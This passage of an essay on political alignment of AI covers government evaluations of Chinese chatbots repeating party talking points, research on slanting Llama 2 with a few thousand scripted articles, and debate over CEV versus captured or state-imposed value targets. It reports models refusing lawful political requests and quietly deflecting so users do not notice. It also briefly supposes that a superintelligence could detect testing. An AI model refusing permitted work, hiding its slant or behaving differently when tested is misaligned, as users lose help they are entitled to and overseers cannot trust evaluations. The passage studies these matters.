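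Kimi scored about 26 percent in Chinese, 7 percent in English and very low in Spanish and Arabic. Its Chinese score was close to that of DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. NIST calls this a measure of censorship, but repeating a claim is closer to promoting it than to withholding information. A model that refused every question would presumably agree with no talking points and so appear completely uncensored.

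In an earlier CAISI report, DeepSeek's V3.1 model followed misleading party talking points in 5 percent of its English answers and 12 percent of its Chinese ones, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quotes CAISI as finding "4 times as many inaccurate and misleading" answers from DeepSeek models as from American ones. The security news site iHLS reports that the test had 190 questions and that DeepSeek's answers "consistently reflected" the party's narratives, but rates of 5 and 12 percent don't support "consistently". CAISI later added questions, so these figures aren't directly comparable with Kimi's.

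The source of these numbers is a reason for some caution. The same DeepSeek report described Chinese models as "adversary AI", according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report*. President Trump's AI Action Plan had asked officials to evaluate how far Chinese models align with state narratives. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* also presents the models as behind American ones in performance, cost and security, a conclusion American companies would like customers to reach.

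Officials of one government chose the questions and decided which of another government's claims counted as misleading. The figures may still be right, and Pan and Xu found a political gap by other means. Raters from several countries could review the same answers to show how much the results depend on the officials' choices. American companies also test their own models. Anthropic reported that Claude scored 94 percent on a test of political even-handedness that the company had designed itself (Fortune, 2026).

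Pan and Xu found that switching to English made fairly little difference to refusals, while Kimi repeated nearly four times as many talking points in Chinese as in English. These findings can both be right because the models and measures were different. One possible reason for Kimi's gap is that its developer put most of its political training into the language that Chinese users and inspectors read. Another is that state-controlled media supply so much of the Chinese text that models learn from.

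### What retraining can undo

DeepSeek and Moonshot release many of their models with *open weights*, so anyone can download the numbers that make up the model, run it on their own computers and train it further. A foreign university could try to undo the effects of the political training.

Downloading a model removes some of the controls, because the keyword lists, the monitoring staff and the threat of suspension belong to the company's service and don't come with the weights. The standard is meant to close this gap for models that companies install on phones and other devices. It requires each device to have a security module that screens the output and stores logs, and it requires the company to update the keyword list regularly when the device is online. A person who takes only the weights can leave that module out, but the behavior that the company trained into the model remains.

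Refusals are probably the easiest to change, because the model often has the information but has learned not to give it. Omissions are harder, because the person retraining the model must first notice what is missing. If censors kept an event out of the training data entirely, someone has to supply new text about it. Kimi's low score in English suggests that its developer did not have to teach it the party's version in every language, so further training might remove much of its slant in Chinese.

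Waight and colleagues needed only a few thousand scripted articles to make Llama 2 more favourable to China's government. Training it in the other direction may take about as few articles, though they did not try it. Removing a slant is also less well defined than adding one, because somebody has to decide what an unslanted answer would be.

Pan and Xu tested one model that users had retrained to refuse less, a version of Llama 2 called Llama2-uncensored. In Chinese it refused 2.8 percent of the political questions, the highest rate among the American models. This is little evidence about Chinese models, since ordinary Llama 2 rarely refused these questions, but it does show that a model's label doesn't reliably indicate how it will behave on a particular subject.

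iHLS, citing the CAISI report, says that modified versions of Chinese models now outnumber those of leading American companies' models on sites such as Hugging Face, where developers share their work. Many of these changes probably have nothing to do with politics. A company that adapts DeepSeek to sort invoices, for example, has no reason to check its answers about Liu Xiaobo.

The people who most need an uncensored model benefit least from the freedom to retrain models. A programmer in Shanghai can remove a model's censorship by retraining it at home, but if she offers it to the public, the Measures apply to her as they do to Baidu. She would have to register the model, and she couldn't, because an honest test would show that it is uncensored.

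### The claim to act for the public

Chinese officials present these requirements as serving more than the party. Article 1 of the Measures lists their purposes as protecting national security, "the societal public interest" and the lawful rights of citizens. Under the standard, developers should bring answers closer to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception", in CSET's translation. That wording sounds like an elicited target, in which a model reflects what most people in the country believe.

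But the standard contains no procedure for finding out what most people believe, and it doesn't ask developers to record disagreement. Developers and inspectors have to judge what is mainstream, and both know which mistakes officials will punish. This makes no difference where the public agrees with the doctrine. The public probably does agree on many subjects, since most people in Nicholson and Huang's survey seemed to sincerely trust the central government.

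The claim fails for the limit on presidential terms, because the same survey suggested that most people didn't privately support ending it. A chatbot that called this the mainstream view would have some evidence, but its developer would risk a finding of harming the national image. The standard doesn't let the developer cite public agreement as a defense.

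## Captured collective targets and official ideology compared

Chinese officials can say that their rules for chatbots serve the public, and a ruling group that has captured a collective-value target can say the same of its AI. Both kinds of AI may refuse to help a citizen with a protest. But the officials are enforcing a doctrine that the state has announced, while the ruling group controls a procedure that is supposed to find out what everyone wants.

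### Four cases side by side

The table sets these two cases beside honest versions of an idealised and an elicited target.

| | Uncaptured idealised target | Uncaptured elicited target | Captured collective target | State-ideology alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the content comes from | Predictions of what everyone would want under better conditions | People's answers in surveys, interviews or deliberation | The ruling group's wishes, under everyone's name | The state's doctrine |
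| Who may revise it | In CEV, humanity's extrapolated wishes | Whoever runs the consultation, ideally after asking people again | The ruling group | The state |
| Can error come to light from within? | Yes, if the predictions are good | Yes, when people change their answers | Only if the ruling group wants to know | Only where officials tolerate criticism |
| Can outsiders see what the developer installed? | Barely | Mostly, if the developer publishes both the answers and the model | They see the official description, which is misleading | They can read the rules, but not how each company applied them |
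| Can dissenters leave? | Only if humanity's extrapolated wishes allow it | Usually, by using another product | Only if the ruling group permits rivals | With difficulty at home, easily abroad |

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) has the most ambitious way of finding errors, because the AI would look for regrets that people have not had yet. As Yudkowsky puts it, "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now." But the AI consults its predictions of people, so it might tell citizens who object today that their future selves disagree with them.

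The people themselves can correct an elicited target if somebody asks them again. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* proposes a council that would select three constitutions for AI. Developers and research organisations could submit candidates, as could members of the public who gathered 100,000 signatures. The chosen constitutions would stay in place for two years.

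People can be consulted about an AI's values without getting to decide them. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) separates alignment from *collective control*, which also depends on who takes part at each stage and how much their input affects the outcome. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) ranks arrangements by how much decision-making power they give the people affected. OpenAI's Democratic Inputs programme, which supported the moral graph, seems to rank low, since the company remained free to use or ignore the results. According to *Bringing AI Participation Down to Scale* (2024), OpenAI by all accounts didn't try to steer the projects, but months after their interim reports it had not clearly explained its own approach to collective alignment.

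State ideology may be corrected less effectively in a chatbot than in a newspaper. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on why Chinese censors often leave harsh criticism online. Rulers learn about corrupt officials and growing grievances from criticism, so they concentrate on removing posts that could help people act together. A chatbot developer can copy the list of dangerous subjects without copying the monitoring that made censorship selective. The developer may also block too much because officials may punish it for permitting a forbidden answer. China's national standard limits this overblocking by also testing for needless refusals.

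### May citizens organise to remove their government?

The same question can be asked about all four procedures. The comparison is an illustration, and only the last case has experimental evidence that comes close to addressing the question.

CEV would take models of every living person's mind as input. Nearly everyone might want some way to remove a government that was starving them, but they would probably agree much less on who may remove it or whether force is acceptable. Since the AI is supposed to leave options open where wishes diverge, it probably wouldn't stop citizens from organising peacefully. Nobody can be confident of this, because nobody can run the procedure, and Yudkowsky accepts that an extrapolated majority might disenfranchise a minority. It is also unclear whether citizens could remove the AI itself. It would shut down if humanity's extrapolated wishes were against it,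 but it might not do so just because a crowd demanded it.

An honest consultation would take in people's answers. Suppose organisers ask a random sample of 500 people, and 400 say yes. With a sampling error of about 3.5 percentage points either way, the organisers can be fairly sure that between 76 and 84 percent of the population would say yes to the same question. They can be less sure what people mean by yes. Almost all of the 400 might accept an election campaign, half might accept a general strike, and a few might accept an armed uprising. A chatbot trained on their answers might say that citizens may protest within the law. *Justice After Identity* warns that a moderate answer like this can hide groups whose judgements rest on incompatible values.

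*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that a public vote and a secret one can produce different results, and asks which would be the real collective will. The secret vote is surely better evidence where people fear their government, but elsewhere a public vote may show what people are willing to defend in front of their neighbours.

A captured target could include the same minds or the same answers as an official ideology. The ruling group might define the imagined citizens as people who had all received a long political education, then announce that people want change to come through the party. A shrewd group would let citizens complain but forbid them to organise, much as Chinese censors do. If a group has captured the target, the answer to a question this important to the group will almost certainly protect it. Inferring capture from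 a reasonable-sounding answer is much harder, because an honest consultation in a cautious country might produce the same words.

State-ideology alignment extends to the official doctrine. According to Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, the Chinese rules forbid content that opposes the constitution's basic principles, as well as subversive content. A model that follows these rules would probably refuse requests for such content or change the subject.

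Liu and colleagues tested something close to this with requests for help with lawful, nonviolent politics on 18 topics. The requests asked for help expressing an opinion or organising people, either for or against the government. Each had three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place, which differed only in the names of the cities and the word for the government. The Chinese models refused more often when the request was about China. Asking for help with organising raised refusals more than opposing the government did, and it raised them even when the organisers supported the government.

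Removing a government is more drastic than any of these requests, so a refusal seems even more likely there. The experiment is good evidence of how these models behave, but it doesn't show that regulation caused the behaviour. Some non-Chinese models are also careful about politics at home. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that two Russian models refused most often when asked about Russian-born political figures, and that a version of Google's Gemini with safety filters refused most often when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries.

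### A method or a list of answers

Yudkowsky regards CEV as different in kind from a doctrine because it specifies a way of finding answers rather than the answers. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he rejects the idea that programmers should give an AI their own moral views, and calls setting its values "an extremely meta operation", one step removed from the values themselves.

Arbital supports this with its example of the ancient Greeks, whose own values would have committed a superintelligence to glorious deaths in battle. The Greeks might have noticed that people sometimes change their minds, and looked for an instruction that allowed for this. The obvious ones don't work:

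- "Do what is right" gives the AI nothing to compute until someone has said what "right" means.
- Letting its values change at random would not help, because many changes are for the worse.
- Asking it to predict what people will believe in a thousand years fails too. The AI's own actions would affect the answer, and if it did nothing, people might by then have altered their brains and accidentally left themselves in permanent bliss.

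Arbital concludes that the Greeks would need a general description of what makes a change an improvement. It offers the same three directions it would use to extrapolate anyone's values: knowledge, arguments and self-knowledge. A Greek could accept that description without knowing that it might lead him away from valuing glorious deaths in battle.

Arbital applies the same reasoning to building in liberal democratic values. It agrees that those values are good, but notes that other things, such as apple pie, are good too, and that even the philosopher William Frankena's long list of things worth having for their own sake is incomplete. Calling every move towards liberal democracy progress assumes that we already know where progress leads. On this view, a liberal government that wrote its constitution into a superintelligence would be making the Greeks' mistake, although its citizens would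 be far better off than under most doctrines.

In the LessWrong discussion *Two questions about CEV that worry me*, one participant asks what evidence there is that values have improved, other than modern people's approval of modern values. Another replies that people use many of the same methods for moral questions as for factual ones, which they have become much better at answering. That success is some reason to trust the methods on moral questions too. But a bad moral theory may never fail as obviously as a bad theory of disease, which eventually fails to cure patients. An ancient Greek could fairly say that Arbital's three kinds of improvement are the ones that modern intellectuals happen to admire.

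The argument also works only while the method can produce an unwelcome answer. A party that decides what the imagined citizens learn can fix the answer while formally keeping the method. Yudkowsky refused to write a bill of rights into CEV partly because "predetermining the outcome makes it a farce", and a captured target is a farce by the same standard. So his distinction separates an honest CEV from a doctrine, but it usually groups the captured target with the doctrine. A target may be an exception if the rulers extrapolate only their own wishes, but do so honestly, because the result could still surprise them.

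### Rulers who speak for the people

A sceptic might answer that CEV differs from official ideology only in degree. Ruling parties also claim to know what people truly want, and have explanations for why people seem to want something else. Arbital lists a similar complaint among common reactions to the subject. The complaint is that someone has to choose how to combine people's wishes, so that person is really deciding what the AI will do, and any talk of higher justice is sophistry.

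A commenter on *What I Think, If Not Why* argues that a person who volunteers to divide a pie into three shares is not on the same moral level as one who seizes the whole pie, even though both act on their own values. The discussion also compares the complaint that all choices of target are equally selfish to calling George Washington "just a tyrant who wanted democracy". These replies refute the complaint, but everyone can see how a pie is divided, whereas the builder of an idealised target also decides what the others would want if they were wiser, and they can't check the result. A party that took everything could say that the others would have wanted it to.

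Berlin objected to treating what someone would choose as what they have chosen. *Beyond Personhood* (2024) reaches a related conclusion from Rousseau's account, in which people help form the general will rather than merely supply data for it, and their continuing commitment makes it legitimate. An honest CEV fails that test almost as badly as a party that rules without elections, since neither requires anyone's agreement. The moral graph does better because its participants helped make it, although nobody asked them to commit themselves to the result.

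The sceptic is right that the two claims sound alike, and that nobody has a record of the people's true will to compare them with. But the procedures can still respond very differently when people change their minds. Suppose 20 of a country's 100 citizens decide that they now want freedom of worship. An honest survey will record the change, and outsiders can repeat the survey to check. An official doctrine stays the same until officials change it. An honest CEV should also respond if the change would last under extrapolation, but outsiders would have to trust its builders that it had. The sceptic therefore has a much stronger case against idealised targets than against elicited ones.

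### Borrowing everyone's authority

A captured collective target could be worse than an openly declared doctrine. People who live under a declared doctrine know whose it is, so they can recognise and oppose it. A ruling group that captures a collective target can claim to act on everyone's values, including those of the people it has overruled.

Some of the critics of public consultation discussed here come close to this claim, though none quite makes it. Aviv Ovadya, who works on public deliberation about AI, told Democracy Technologies that the biggest risk of company-run processes is "a permanent form of democracy washing". He added that processes led by governments and civil organisations run the same risk. The political scientist Jane Suiter worried about who sets the agenda. *Why Most Efforts Towards Democratic AI Fall Short* argues that laboratories get good publicity from consultations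 without accepting real institutional checks, and that public feedback often ends up as market research. These complaints concern weak consultations, which a company can ignore without capturing anything, whereas capture would put the same good publicity to a more dangerous use.

That publicity is valuable because people have good reasons to respect a real public decision. Gabriel argues that democratic processes can show that people have actively endorsed an AI's principles, and that systems which make decisions for whole nations may need such endorsement. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) goes further, suggesting that the will of humanity may be the only universal target sure to preserve humanity's power to choose its future. Anyone who resisted a system said to follow the will of humanity could look like an enemy of humanity, while rejecting a party's doctrine only makes someone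 an opponent of that party.

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) treats legitimacy as depending on whether the people under a system accept its authority as justified. By that standard, a ruling group's fraud might count as legitimate if it deceived people well enough to win their acceptance. People's acceptance of a collective-value target is therefore poor evidence unless they can also find out how the builders arrived at the target.

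Still, official ideology is less open in practice than this comparison implies. A deleted post leaves a gap that researchers can count, as Liu and colleagues point out, but only the user sees a chatbot's refusal. When Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment in Chinese, the models more often deflected the question instead of plainly refusing, which a user might not notice. Governments also present their doctrines as the people's own values, so they borrow some of the same authority as a captured collective target.

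Openness may also do little good, since a citizen can know exactly what the doctrine says and still go to prison for opposing it. A ruling group that pretends to consult everyone at least has to keep up the pretence, so its critics can demand things such as a secret ballot or the full list of definitions it tried. The content of the target may also matter more than how honestly its owners describe it. A company that secretly tilts a chatbot's advice on one tax does far less harm than a state that openly trains its models to help persecute a minority.

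The argument that a captured collective target is worse than an official ideology is strongest when both would treat people equally badly and people could still act on what they learned. The captured target is then worse because its victims may not know there is anything to oppose. Kazeev and Phan similarly argue that, in ordinary training, people can contest explicit principles more easily than norms hidden in raters' preferences.

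### Chatbots and a superintelligence

Yudkowsky designed CEV for a superintelligence that nobody could replace, and much of the comparison changes when the AI is a chatbot. The Greeks argument, for example, is weaker for a chatbot. A company that builds liberal democratic values into one can revise them in the next version, so its mistakes need not last for a million years. Kazeev and Phan's fixed floor is easier to defend for the same reason. The case for fixing only a method becomes strong when an AI is powerful enough to keep its first instructions in force, although a method is harder to inspect than a list of values.

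By contrast, an open doctrine is less of an advantage with a superintelligence than with a chatbot. Users who discover that a chatbot follows a party line can sometimes switch to another, and researchers can expose a hidden bias by asking several models the same question. A single superintelligence would have no rival to compare it with. If it already enforced a ruling group's wishes, citizens might gain little from learning whose wishes they were. They would need to know before anyone switched it on, while its builders could still refuse to continue and other people could still stop them.

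A superintelligence would also remove a restraint on ordinary rulers, the risk that persecution will start a civil war. Cederborg observes in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* that a narrow majority with only a weak wish to persecute a minority won't vote to do so if the vote would lead to civil war. If an AI guarantees that the majority will win, that weak wish may be enough for it to vote for persecution. A party with an official doctrine would gain the same guarantee, so the restraint disappears whether or not the rulers claim to represent everyone.

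The experiments on Chinese models show that a developer can release a model that treats a political request differently depending on whose government it concerns, and that users would have trouble noticing this from their own conversations. The experiments do not show how a superintelligence would behave, but this problem would be at least as serious with a more capable system, which might detect when researchers were testing it.
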